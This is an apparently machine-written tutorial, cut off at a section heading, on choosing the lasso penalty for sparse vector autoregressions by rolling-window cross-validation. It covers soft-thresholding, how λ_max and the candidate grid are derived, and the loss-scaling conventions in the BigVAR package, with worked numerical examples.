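# Rolling-window cross-validation for choosing penalty parameters in sparse time-series forecasting models

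## What does the penalty parameter do in a sparse forecasting model?

Rolling-window cross-validation, or rolling validation, tunes forecasting models that have more coefficients than their data can reliably estimate. These models use a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the penalty parameter λ sets its strength. Rolling validation tries several values of λ on a stretch of past data, forecasts each observation in that stretch using only earlier observations, and keeps the value with the smallest average squared error. Economists use it to forecast output, prices and interest rates from large sets of indicators. Researchers in finance, genomics and neuroscience also face the problem of many series and short records.

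### Counting the coefficients

The standard model for forecasting several series together is the vector autoregression (VAR), which Christopher Sims popularised in economics in 1980. It predicts each of k series from the last p values of all k series:

$$y_t = \nu + \Phi^{(1)} y_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi^{(p)} y_{t-p} + u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of k values at time t, ν holds one intercept per series, and $u_t$ is noise that is unpredictable from past values. Each $\Phi^{(\ell)}$ is a k × k table of coefficients for lag ℓ. For instance, the entry in row i and column j of $\Phi^{(2)}$ multiplies the value of series j two periods ago in the forecast of series i.

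Each of the p lags has a table of k² coefficients, so the model has k²p coefficients besides the intercepts. With four lags, twenty series need 1,600 coefficients and forty need 6,400, because the count grows with the square of the number of series. Fifty years of quarterly data supply only 200 observations of each series. Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017) write in *VARX-L* that most applications of the unrestricted VAR therefore use no more than six series.

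Leaving series out can also produce misleading results. Song and Bickel (2011), in *Large Vector Auto Regressions*, cite the "price puzzle", a finding from small models that prices rise after a central bank tightens policy. The finding is an artefact of omitting forward-looking variables such as commodity prices.

Least squares, the usual way to fit a VAR, picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the fitting data. This amounts to k separate regressions, one per series. With 20 series and four lags, each regression has 80 slopes to estimate from 196 usable observations, because the first four quarters serve only as lags. With 50 series it would have 200 slopes, and infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. Basu and Matteson (2021), in *A Survey of Estimation Methods for Sparse High-dimensional Time Series Models*, point out that even when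 the number of observations is close to the number of coefficients, the estimates vary greatly from sample to sample and forecast poorly.

Regression theory shows how much overfitting raises forecast error. Suppose a least-squares regression has q coefficients, n observations, fixed predictors and independent noise of variance σ². The expected average squared error is σ²(1 − q/n) on the fitting data and σ²(1 + q/n) on fresh observations at the same predictor values. With q = 80 and n = 196, these are 0.59σ² and 1.41σ². The coefficients partly fit noise that will not recur, which lowers the expected error on the fitting data by 0.41σ² and raises it on fresh observations by the same amount. In a VAR the predictors are past values of noisy series, so the formulas hold only approximately.

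### How the lasso produces exact zeros

The lasso adds to least squares a charge for the size of the coefficients. For a VAR it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t} \Big\lVert y_t - \nu - \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \Phi^{(\ell)} y_{t-\ell} \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\sum_{i,j} \big|\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big|$$

The first part is half the sum of squared errors across all series and dates, and the second is λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The intercepts are not penalized. The factor ½ only rescales λ, but not all authors include it, and some also divide by the number of observations, so the same λ may give a different penalty strength in different programs. *Autotune* (2025), a paper on tuning the lasso automatically, explains that this problem too splits into k regressions. These normally share one λ.

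The effect of λ is easiest to see on one coefficient b with the others held fixed. Let $Z_t$ be its predictor and $R_t$ the part of the target series that the other coefficients leave unexplained, and write S for the sum of $R_t Z_t$ over the fitting data. Least squares would set b to $S / \sum Z_t^2$. The lasso solution, which Nicholson and colleagues derive in their appendix, is

$$b = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(S)\,\max(|S| - \lambda,\ 0)}{\sum Z_t^2}$$

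This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves S toward zero by λ and stops at zero. If a predictor's squared values sum to 100 and S = 30, least squares gives a coefficient of 0.30, and a penalty of λ = 12 reduces it to (30 − 12)/100 = 0.18. For a weaker predictor with the same sum of squares and S = −8, least squares gives −0.08 and the same penalty gives exactly zero. When the predictors are correlated, changing one coefficient changes $R_t$ for the others, so the algorithm cycles through all the coefficients until they settle.

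The zeros come from the corner that the absolute value has at zero. Moving b a tiny distance away from zero lowers the first part of the objective by |S| per unit of distance and raises the second by λ per unit. If |S| is below λ, the move raises the objective, so b stays at zero. Ridge regression, an older method, instead penalizes squared coefficients, and that penalty is negligible close to zero. Some move away from zero therefore always lowers the objective, and with λ = 12 the weaker predictor would keep a coefficient of about −0.065.

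Forecasters standardise their series, giving each a mean of zero and a variance of one, before applying a single λ because S in the formula depends on units. Suppose an interest rate in percent has S = 5, so that a penalty of 12 removes it. In hundredths of a percent, every value is 100 times larger, S becomes 500, and the same penalty leaves the rate with almost its full least-squares effect. The scale of the target series also matters, because a series with large swings produces large values of S throughout its equation. Song and Bickel weight each coefficient's penalty by the standard deviation of its predictor, which amounts to standardising the predictors.

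Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the lasso for ordinary regression. He wanted to combine the stability of ridge regression with the short, readable models that subset selection produces, and he accepted some bias in exchange for less variance. Hsu, Hung and Chang (2008), in *Subset selection for vector autoregressive processes using Lasso*, applied the lasso to vector autoregressions (VARs). In their simulations with small samples, it had lower prediction error than several conventional ways of selecting coefficients. Song and Bickel then treated a series' own lags separately from the lags of other series and chose their penalties by what they called a "rolling scheme". The lasso is still used in forecasting. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) includes it among its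 methods and leaves the penalty parameter λ "to be decided by the user".

Other penalties, in which λ plays the same role, remove coefficients in blocks. Nicholson and colleagues' lag-group penalty uses the square root of the sum of squares of each table $\Phi^{(\ell)}$. This function has a corner only where the whole table is zero, so a lag enters or leaves the model for all series at once. Their own/other penalty splits each table into the diagonal, which holds the coefficients on each series' own past, and the off-diagonal entries. With 20 series, each lag has one group of 20 coefficients and one of 380, and the penalty weights each group by the square root of its size to avoid favoring large groups. Another variant combines a group penalty with the lasso, so that single coefficients can be zero within a group that stays in the model.

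### From no penalty to an empty model

At λ = 0 the lasso is least squares. As λ rises, coefficients shrink and become zero. At λ_max, the smallest penalty at which every coefficient is zero, only the intercepts remain and the forecast for each series is its past average. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias and the variance of the forecast itself. Raising λ increases the bias, which is the systematic error from coefficients that are too small, and reduces the variance, which arises because another sample would have given different coefficients.

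A constructed example puts numbers on the exchange. Take one equation with 196 observations and 80 standardised, mutually uncorrelated predictors, and let the noise be normal with variance one. Five predictors have a true coefficient of 3/14, about 0.21, and the other 75 have none. Soft-thresholding then gives these expected values:

| λ | Coefficients that survive | Squared error on the fitting data | Squared error on new data |
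|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| 14 | 29 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 21 | 15 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 8 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 42 | 3 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Above λ_max | 0 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

As λ increases, error on new data falls steeply at first, because a small penalty removes many useless coefficients and shrinks the useful ones only slightly. The error is lowest near λ = 21, then rises as the penalty shrinks the five real effects further. Even at the best value, the penalty takes about 0.11 off each remaining coefficient, half of the true effect, and about ten of the 75 useless predictors are still in the model. Basu and Matteson also note that the lasso tends to select many false positives. Between λ = 14 and λ = 28, the error changes by about 2%, while the number of nonzero coefficients drops from 29 to eight. A λ that forecasts well is therefore weak evidence about which coefficients are truly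 zero.

Error on the fitting data only ever moves one way. To see that this holds for any data, compare two penalties λ₁ < λ₂. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of squared errors of the two solutions, and L₁ and L₂ for their sums of absolute coefficients. Each solution is the best one at its own penalty, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}R_1 + \lambda_1 L_1 \le \tfrac{1}{2}R_2 + \lambda_1 L_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}R_2 + \lambda_2 L_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}R_1 + \lambda_2 L_1$$

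Adding the two inequalities gives L₂ ≤ L₁, and the first inequality then gives R₁ ≤ R₂. A smaller penalty never fits worse, so choosing λ by the fit would always lead to zero. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* states more generally that enough parameters always give a perfect fit, and that a good fit does not guarantee good forecasts.

Forecasters therefore judge λ on observations that played no part in the fit. A one-step forecast made at time t, the forecast origin, uses coefficients estimated from data up to t and nothing later:

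$$\hat y_{t+1} = \hat\nu + \hat\Phi^{(1)} y_t + \dots + \hat\Phi^{(p)} y_{t-p+1}$$

The fitted values that regression software reports look similar, but their coefficients come from the whole sample, including the observation that they are supposed to predict. With genuine forecasts from N origins, the mean-square forecast error (MSFE) of a penalty is

$$\mathrm{MSFE}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \big\lVert \hat y^{\lambda}_{t+1} - y_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

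The double bars add up the squared errors of all k series. This is a second reason to standardise, since otherwise the series with the largest scale would dominate the choice of λ for all the others. For a horizon of h steps, $y_{t+h}$ and its forecast replace $y_{t+1}$ and its forecast.

Nicholson and colleagues tested the effect of a penalty on 195 quarters of US data. They forecast 20 macroeconomic indicators from four lags of those indicators and of 20 others, which makes 3,200 coefficients. They chose λ by rolling validation and scored the forecasts on the last 15 years. One quarter ahead, least squares with lag lengths chosen by Akaike's information criterion had an MSFE 5.02 times that of forecasting each series' past average. The lasso's ratio was 0.81, with 91% of the coefficients at zero on average. The own/other penalty did slightly better at 0.78, and the lag-group penalty did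 worse at 0.87. Most of the gap between 5.02 and 0.81 came from overfitting. The stricter Bayesian information criterion, which tends to keep fewer lags, brought least squares down to 0.95 with no penalty on individual coefficients. Four quarters ahead, the indicators were much less predictable. The lasso set 96% of the coefficients to zero, and its MSFE was 0.97 times that of the past average.

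## How does rolling validation choose the penalty, step by step?

Rolling validation starts by cutting the series into three consecutive periods. For T observations, Nicholson and colleagues place the cuts at

$$T_1 = \lfloor T/3 \rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad T_2 = \lfloor 2T/3 \rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Observations 1 to T₁ make up the initialisation period, which serves only for fitting. Observations T₁ + 1 to T₂ make up the training period, and the errors in forecasting them decide λ. The remaining observations form the hold-out period, whose forecasts measure how accurate the chosen model is. Before starting, the forecaster also fixes the number of lags p, often four for quarterly data and twelve for monthly data, and draws up a grid of candidate penalties that runs down from λ_max.

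### The procedure

For one-step forecasts, the steps are these:

1. Fit the model to observations 1 to T₁, once for every candidate λ.
2. Forecast observation T₁ + 1 with each fitted model and record the squared error, added up over the k series.
3. Add observation T₁ + 1 to the fitting data, refit the model for every candidate, and forecast observation T₁ + 2.
4. Go on adding one observation at a time until the models fitted to observations 1 to T₂ − 1 have forecast observation T₂.
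5. Average the squared errors of each candidate and keep the λ with the smallest average.
6. With that λ fixed, continue in the same way through the hold-out period, refitting the coefficients at each origin and recording the errors.

The coefficients change at every origin, and only λ carries over from step 5 to step 6. To forecast beyond the observed data, the forecaster refits the model to all T observations with the same λ.

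With T = 100, the cuts fall at T₁ = 33 and T₂ = 66:

| Period | First fit uses | First forecast | Last fit uses | Last forecast | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–33 | 34 | 1–65 | 66 | 33 |
| Hold-out | 1–66 | 67 | 1–99 | 100 | 34 |

The ten candidate penalties need 330 fits in the training period, and the chosen one needs 34 more in the hold-out period. The models fitted to observations 1 to 49 forecast observation 50, which is included in the fitting data from the next origin on. Each target is forecast before any model is fitted to it.

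Standardising can break this rule. If the forecaster divides each series by its standard deviation over all T observations, the scale of the earliest fitting data depends partly on values from the hold-out period. A worked example in the guide to BigVAR, the R package that Nicholson and colleagues wrote for these models, avoids the problem by using only the mean and standard deviation of the observations up to T₁.

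The first fits can have fewer observations than coefficients. In the US application described earlier, the initialisation period covered 68 quarters, from 1959 to early 1976. Four of those quarters served only as lags, so each equation had at most 64 observations for estimating 160 slopes (40 series times four lags). Least squares has no unique solution in that case, but the lasso can still produce a forecast. Nicholson and colleagues then used 66 quarters to choose λ and 60 to measure accuracy.

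For a general horizon h, the forecaster minimises the MSFE over origins from T₁ to T₂ − h:

$$\mathrm{MSFE}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2-h} \big\lVert y_{t+h} - \hat y^{\lambda}_{t+h} \big\rVert^2, \qquad N = T_2 - T_1 - h + 1$$

Nicholson and colleagues regard squared error as the natural criterion because the model minimises squared errors, but a forecaster with other priorities can use another measure.

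This example uses invented numbers for one series of 12 observations, so T₁ = 4, T₂ = 8 and the training period has four forecasts.

| Origin | Observation forecast | Squared error, λ = 5 | Squared error, λ = 10 | Squared error, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.69 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Sum | | 3.74 | 2.66 | 3.66 |
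| MSFE | | 0.935 | 0.665 | 0.915 |

The procedure selects λ = 10, although that penalty gave the best forecast at only one of the four origins. The smallest penalty was best at two origins, but it also produced the two largest errors in the table, and squaring gives large errors extra weight. Using a single origin would have selected any of the three penalties, depending on the date.

### Small differences between published formulas

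The divisor in the formula above equals the number of terms in the sum. Other versions use different divisors. In the BigVAR guide on CRAN, the sum for T = 100 has 33 terms, but the divisor is T₂ − T₁ − 1 = 32. *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression* (Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues, 2018) also divides by the number of series.

The divisor does not affect the choice of λ, provided it is positive and the same for every candidate. If S(λ) is the sum of squared errors and c is such a divisor, S(λ) / c is smallest exactly where S(λ) is smallest. In the invented example, dividing by three instead of four gives 1.247, 0.887 and 1.220, and λ = 10 still has the smallest error. The divisor affects only the reported figure, which is about 3% larger with 32 than with 33, so it matters when comparing error figures from two programs.

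Using a different set of forecasts can change the chosen penalty, because it changes the sums. Suppose the example had a fifth forecast, with squared errors of 0.09, 1.21 and 2.25 for the three penalties. The sums would become 3.83, 3.87 and 5.91, and the choice would move to λ = 5.

The sample output in the BigVAR guide, with T = 100 and cuts at 33 and 66, has 34 rows of training errors, one more than the guide's formula implies. In *VARX-L*, Nicholson and colleagues start the hold-out forecasts at origin T₂ − h, so the first target is the last training observation, whereas the guide's hold-out period starts at observation T₂ + 1. With dozens of forecasts, one more or one fewer changes the chosen λ only when two candidates have nearly equal errors, and then either would work about equally well.

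Song and Bickel instead divide the MSFE of each series by the MSFE of a random walk with drift, which forecasts the latest value plus the average past change. When a penalty applies to only one series, this divisor is a constant and doesn't affect the choice. When several series share a penalty, Song and Bickel add up the ratios, so series with smaller divisors get more weight. If the random walk has an MSFE of 0.1 for one series and 2.0 for another, an equal reduction in squared error counts 20 times as much for the first. Slow-moving series, which a random walk forecasts well, therefore have more influence on the shared penalty than they would under the plain MSFE.

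### Expanding and fixed-length windows

The steps above use an expanding window, in which the fitting data grow by one observation at each origin. With T = 100, the first fit uses 33 observations, the last fit in the training period uses 65, and the last fit in the hold-out period uses 99. A fixed-length window instead uses only the most recent w observations for each fit. With w = 33, the fit at origin 65 would use observations 33 to 65.

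The word "rolling" is ambiguous. In "rolling validation" it means that the forecast origin moves forward, whether or not the start of the window does. Many forecasters use "rolling window" only for a fixed-length window, as Nicholson and colleagues do in their paper on lag structure, where they contrast it with an expanding one. In BigVAR, the window setting defaults to zero, which produces an expanding window. So a study that reports "rolling cross-validation" without giving a window length may well have used all the past data at each origin.

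The same λ also shrinks the coefficients by different amounts in the two kinds of window. The lasso objective given earlier sums squared errors without averaging them, so the penalty moves a coefficient toward zero by λ divided by the sum of its predictor's squared values. For a standardised predictor, that sum is about n, the number of observations in the fit. The table below assumes λ = 12, uncorrelated predictors and noise with variance one, and ignores the few rows lost to lags. The standard error of a least-squares coefficient is then about 1/√n.

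| Observations in the fit | Shrinkage of each coefficient | Shrinkage in standard errors | Chance that a useless predictor survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.36 | 2.1 | 4% |
| 65 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 99 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 23% |

If the software sums the squared errors, an unchanged λ lets more noise into the model as the window expands. Averaging them makes the model stricter instead, because a penalty that takes 0.2 off every coefficient amounts to 1.1 standard errors with 33 observations and 2.0 with 99.

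Theory suggests an intermediate choice. Song and Bickel prove an error bound for the lasso on a single series. With averaged squared errors and a given degree of dependence over time, the penalty in their bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. With summed squared errors, the equivalent penalty is proportional to √n. When T = 100, the training fits use 49 observations on average and the hold-out fits use 82.5, so by this rule the hold-out period needs a summed-error penalty about 1.3 times as large as the training period's.

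That mismatch is modest, since neighbouring candidates on the ten-value grid that Nicholson and colleagues recommend differ by a factor of about 1.4. It grows if the forecaster keeps the same λ for years while the data accumulate. BigVAR can choose λ again after every hold-out forecast, which limits the problem but requires many more fits.

With a fixed-length window, a given λ keeps the same strength throughout because every fit has the same number of observations. However, the fits ignore older data that an expanding window would use. At origin 99, a window of 33 observations uses a third of the available data, which makes the coefficients noisier. Song and Bickel accept this drawback and fit each model to the most recent ten years of monthly data, or 120 observations, even though a single lag of their 131 series requires 131 slopes per equation. Whether old observations help or harm depends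 on how much the series has changed since.

### Forecasts more than one step ahead

A forecaster with quarterly data may want to know next year's value as well as next quarter's, and can use either an iterated or a direct forecast. An iterated forecast applies the one-step model repeatedly. It forecasts t + 1, uses that forecast in place of the unknown value to forecast t + 2, and so on up to t + h. A direct forecast uses coefficients fitted separately for each horizon h, by regressing each observation on the values h, h + 1, …, h + p − 1 periods before it. It then combines the latest p observations using those coefficients, in the same way as the one-step formula.

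With the direct method, the fit at each origin can use only rows whose targets have been observed by then, because later targets would bring future data into the fit. For example, with T = 100, h = 4 and four lags, the latest usable row at origin 33 has observation 33 as its target and observations 26 to 29 as its predictors. The fitted model then uses observations 30 to 33 to forecast observation 37. The usable rows have targets 8 to 33, so there are 26 of them, compared with 29 for one-step forecasts from the same origin.

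The last training origin is 62, since its target is observation 66, so the training period supplies 30 forecasts instead of 33. Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017), in *BigVAR*, instead begin at origin T₁ − h + 1, which is 30 here. This keeps the first target at observation 34 and the number of forecasts at 33 for every horizon. The two conventions are the same at h = 1, but at longer horizons they average over different forecasts, which can lead to different penalties.

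Long-horizon errors also carry less information than their number suggests, because they overlap. The four-step errors from origins 40 and 41 both include the unpredictable shocks of periods 42, 43 and 44. A large shock in one period therefore affects several consecutive forecast errors, and 30 such errors are less useful for comparing candidate penalties than 30 independent ones would be.

Whether an iterated or a direct forecast is more accurate depends on whether the model is right. Suppose a series follows $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,y_{t-2}$ plus noise and has a variance of one, but the forecaster includes only one lag. With plenty of data, the one-step coefficient is about 0.71, so the iterated two-step forecast multiplies the latest value by 0.71², or 0.51. The direct regression fits the two-step relation itself and gives 0.66, the best multiplier for a one-lag model. The expected squared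 error is 0.590 for the iterated forecast and 0.568 for the direct one, because iteration compounds the mistake in the one-step model.

If the forecaster had the correct lags, the iterated method would have the advantage, because one-step regressions have less noisy targets and yield more precise coefficients. Nicholson and colleagues describe the same trade-off, citing a 2006 comparison by Marcellino, Stock and Watson. In *VARX-L* they prefer direct forecasts for large models, where some misspecification is likely. Direct forecasts are also the default in BigVAR. They are the only option when the model includes outside series that it does not forecast, since iteration would need future values of those series.

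Under either method, the forecaster should choose λ at the horizon of interest, using h-step errors in the MSFE. Direct forecasts use a different regression for each horizon, so a penalty tuned for the one-step model may not suit the four-step model. In the US application, the lasso kept fewer coefficients four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead.

Iterated forecasts reuse the same coefficients at every step, so shrinkage compounds with the horizon. If the true coefficient of a one-lag model is 0.8 and the penalty reduces it to 0.72, the one-step multiplier is 10% too small. Four steps ahead, the multiplier is 0.72⁴ = 0.27 instead of 0.8⁴ = 0.41, which is a third too small. With quarterly data, a penalty that does little harm one quarter ahead can therefore flatten the forecast a year ahead.

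Iterated forecasting also takes less computation than direct forecasting, because the same fitted models produce the forecasts for every horizon. A forecaster can therefore compute a separate MSFE and choose a separate λ for each horizon with almost no extra work. Direct forecasting needs a new set of fits for each horizon.

### Where the scheme came from

Forecasters tested finished models by moving the forecast origin forward long before they used this method to tune penalties. In a 2000 review of out-of-sample tests, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Leonard Tashman argued for this "rolling-origin" evaluation over tests from a single origin. A single origin gives only one forecast at each horizon, and its error may reflect an unusual date more than the quality of the model.

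Papers on large VARs often trace the use of such forecasts for tuning to *Large Bayesian VARs* by Marta Bańbura, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2010. The attribution is loose. The paper shrinks coefficients toward prior values without setting them to exactly zero, and it ties the amount of shrinkage to the number of series. The journal version chooses that amount so that a large model's in-sample fit to a few target series matches a small VAR's over an early training period. The method needs a target for fit because, as with the lasso, minimising in-sample error would lead to no shrinkage at all.

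Song and Bickel describe their parameters as giving a "desired fit", but they choose them by minimising the error of forecasts from a moving origin, relative to a random walk. They use the same forecasts, from January 1970 to December 2003, both to choose the penalties and to report accuracy. Without a separate hold-out period, the reported accuracy looks better than it would on new data.

Nicholson and colleagues added the third period so that they no longer evaluate λ on the data used to choose it. They credit Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin for the idea of minimising forecast error, although Song and Bickel's procedure is closer to theirs. The difference affects their comparison on the 20 US indicators, where the Bayesian model's MSFE one quarter ahead was 0.94 times that of the past average, against 0.81 for the lasso. Nicholson and colleagues tuned both models by rolling validation, which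 treats them equally but does not test the Bayesian model with the tuning rule its creators used.

The cuts at one third and two thirds are a convention, and Nicholson and colleagues do not always follow it. For the penalties that favour short lags, they select λ on the last third of the data. In their simulations, they fit the models to all but the final observation of each series and measure accuracy on that observation, using 500 series in each scenario. They can test on one observation per series because simulated series are easy to generate. There is only one historical record for the US, so there the paper returns to three periods, selecting λ on forecasts for 1977 to 1992 and measuring accuracy on forecasts for 1992 to 2007.

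A forecaster may also move the cuts to avoid an unusual episode. *BigVAR* does this with four US series that run from 1959 to 2015. The default training period, 1978 to 1996, would have included the high inflation and sharp interest-rate rises of the early 1980s. To reduce the influence of the early 1980s on the penalty, the paper uses forecasts for 1985 to 2005 to choose λ instead. This removes the earlier years from the errors that determine λ, but an expanding window still uses them to fit the coefficients at every origin. Only a window that drops old observations would remove them from the coefficients as well.

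## How is the grid of candidate penalties built?

The grid has n penalties, running from λ_max down to λ_max/D, where D is the grid's depth. The value of λ_max depends on the data, and larger penalties are left out because they all give the same empty model. The forecaster chooses D and n, usually by rule of thumb.

### Deriving λ_max for the lasso

Let Y be the table of targets, with one row per series and one column per usable date, and let Z be the matching table of lagged values, with one row per predictor. Subtracting each row's mean accounts for the intercepts. For target series i and predictor j, S_ij is the sum over dates of the products of their centered values. The table ZYᵀ contains all these sums.

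To see when no other model beats the empty one, take any table of coefficients Φ, with all lags side by side, and write Q for the lasso objective with half the sum of squared errors. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$Q(\Phi) - Q(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Phi Z \rVert^2 - \sum_{i,j} \Phi_{ij} S_{ij} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |\Phi_{ij}| \;\ge\; \sum_{i,j} |\Phi_{ij}|\,\big(\lambda - |S_{ij}|\big)$$

The inequality holds because the squared term cannot be negative and $\Phi_{ij} S_{ij}$ is at most $|\Phi_{ij}||S_{ij}|$. If λ is at least as large as every |S_ij|, the right-hand side is never negative, so the empty model is optimal. If some |S_ij| exceeds λ, moving that one coefficient slightly away from zero lowers the objective, as the corner argument in the first section showed. Therefore

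$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_{i,j} |S_{ij}| = \lVert ZY^\top \rVert_\infty$$

Suppose series A takes the values 1, 3, 0, 4, 5 and series B the values 3, 1, 0, 0, 3, and the model has one lag. Four dates are usable, and after subtracting the means the two tables contain these numbers:

| Date | Target A | Target B | Previous A | Previous B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
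| 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

For target B and the previous value of A, the sum is 0 − 1 + 2 + 4 = 5. The other three sums are −1 (A on its own past), −3 (A on the past of B) and −1 (B on its own past), so λ_max = 5. At λ = 4, only the coefficient on the previous value of A in B's equation is nonzero. The squared previous values of A add up to 10, so soft-thresholding sets this coefficient to (5 − 4)/10 = 0.1.

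When all series share a grid, a single pair of series determines its largest penalty, λ_max. With standardised data, S_ij is roughly the number of dates times the correlation between the target and the lagged value. If the strongest such correlation is 0.6 over 196 quarters, λ_max is about 118, even if the other series depend only weakly on the past.

### How the loss convention changes the numbers

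Programs write the lasso objective in several ways. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant does not change which coefficients minimise it, but it does multiply the penalty. In the example, n = 4 dates, and each row of this table describes the same two models:

| First part of the objective | λ_max | In the example | Equivalent of λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squared errors | max \|S\| | 5 | 4 |
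| Sum of squared errors | 2 max \|S\| | 10 | 8 |
| Half the average squared error | max \|S\| / n | 1.25 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 2 max \|S\| / n | 2.5 | 2 |

Nicholson and colleagues use both conventions for the sum in *VARX-L*, leaving out the factor ½ in the main text and including it in the appendix, where they derive the algorithms. The starting values they list match the appendix, so a programmer who combined them with the main-text objective would begin the lasso grid at half of λ_max and miss the sparsest models.

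In BigVAR's *R/BigVARSupportFunctions.R*, the function that builds the grid takes the largest absolute entry of ZYᵀ for the lasso and does not divide by the number of rows, which is the formula for half the summed loss. The same function does divide by the number of rows for SCAD and MCP, two penalties that shrink large coefficients less than the lasso does. A λ of 0.1 is therefore a very different penalty for the lasso than for MCP, even within BigVAR.

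Printed output in the BigVAR guide on CRAN supports this reading. The guide fits three simulated series with a lasso grid that starts at 4.146. If the package averaged half the squared errors, λ_max could not exceed the largest variance among the series. Forecasting the mean gives an MSFE of 0.244 for all three series together, so any single variance is unlikely to be much higher. The much larger starting value suggests that the package sums the errors instead.

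The convention is harmless if the program computes λ_max itself, because every candidate changes by the same factor, but it matters when someone copies λ from a paper or enters it by hand. The guide's first example fits two lags of the same simulated data with λ = 1, which is a moderate penalty in BigVAR. In a program that averages half the squared errors, λ_max for these data would be around 0.07, so λ = 1 would set every coefficient to zero.

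### Starting values for group penalties

A group penalty needs its own λ_max because whole blocks of coefficients enter the model together. The table lists Nicholson and colleagues' starting values and applies them to the example. S_q is the block of sums for group q, ‖S_q‖ is the square root of its sum of squares, and ρ_q is the number of coefficients in the group. In a penalty that combines the lasso with a group penalty, the mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, is the lasso's share. By default α = 1/(k + 1), which is 1/3 for two series.

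| Penalty | Starting value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Largest \|S_ij\| | 5 |
| Lag group | Largest ‖S_q‖ | 6 |
| Own/other | Largest ‖S_q‖/√ρ_q | 4.12 |
| Lag group with lasso | α times the lag-group value | 2 |
| Own/other with lasso | α times the own/other value | 1.37 |
| Endogenous-first | Largest ‖S_i‖ over target series i | Needs outside series |

The endogenous-first penalty lets outside series enter the model at a given lag only if the modelled series also enter there.

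The lag-group value follows from the same reasoning as the lasso's. Suppose the whole block Φ^(q) moves a small distance from zero, where distance is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The loss falls fastest when the block is proportional to S_q, and it then falls by ‖S_q‖ per unit of distance, while the penalty rises by λ. The block therefore stays at zero as long as ‖S_q‖ ≤ λ. The example has one lag, whose four sums give √(1 + 9 + 25 + 1) = 6. This exceeds the lasso's value because the block combines all four weak relationships, whereas the lasso treats them separately.

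When Nicholson and colleagues derive the algorithm, they absorb the group's size weight, which is k for a full lag table, into λ. Without outside series, the weight is the same for every lag, so absorbing it only rescales the grid. Under the own/other penalty, the groups differ in size, so its formula divides by √ρ_q.

The formula for the lag group with lasso cannot be right for small α. As α approaches zero, the formula approaches zero, but the penalty becomes a pure group penalty, whose starting value in the example is 6. With half the summed loss and the size weight absorbed into λ, the exact value at α = 1/3 is about 5.2, while the formula gives 2. The package divides by α instead of multiplying, which gives 18. That is much too high, but it is always enough to set the whole block to zero, because at λ = ‖S_q‖/α the lasso part of the penalty alone has strength ‖S_q‖, which is at least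 as large as each individual sum in the block.

### Equal ratios between candidates

Once λ_max is known, the usual grid places its points at equal distances on a logarithmic scale:

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_{\max} \cdot D^{-(i-1)/(n-1)}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

The grid runs from λ_max down to λ_max/D in n points, each smaller than the one before by a factor of D^(1/(n−1)). The guide on CRAN uses D = 150 and n = 10 for its 100 observations of three series with four lags, so the factor is 150^(1/9) ≈ 1.745. The table compares this grid with an evenly spaced one that has the same endpoints.

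| Point | Equal ratios | Equal differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.146 | 4.146 |
| 2 | 2.376 | 3.688 |
| 3 | 1.362 | 3.231 |
| 4 | 0.780 | 2.773 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 2.316 |
| 6 | 0.256 | 1.858 |
| 7 | 0.147 | 1.400 |
| 8 | 0.084 | 0.943 |
| 9 | 0.048 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.0276 | 0.0276 |

The equal-ratio column matches the grid that the package prints. With equal differences, nine of the ten candidates would be at least 0.485 and the other would be 0.0276, leaving an almost 18-fold range with no candidates.

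Equal ratios between successive values suit λ because shrinkage is proportional to it. Raising λ by 0.5 doubles the shrinkage at λ = 0.5 but increases it by only a seventh at λ = 3.5. The forecaster also doesn't know in advance whether the best penalty is a half or a hundredth of λ_max, and equal ratios cover both possibilities equally well. A logarithmic grid never reaches λ = 0, but this doesn't matter for a large model, in which least squares has no unique solution.

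Any penalty between the endpoints is within a factor of 1.32 of the nearest candidate, which is the square root of the ratio between neighboring candidates. In the constructed example of the first section, a penalty 1.33 times the best one raised the error on new data by about 2%, so a grid this coarse would have added little error there.

The default grid is logarithmic, although the guide's text lists a linear grid as the default. The package's manual, *Dimension Reduction Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Nicholson, Matteson and Bien, 2026), gives the logarithmic grid as the default. The guide's own output confirms this, since the fitted object has the linear option switched off and its grid has constant ratios between successive values.

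### Empty models at the top of the grid

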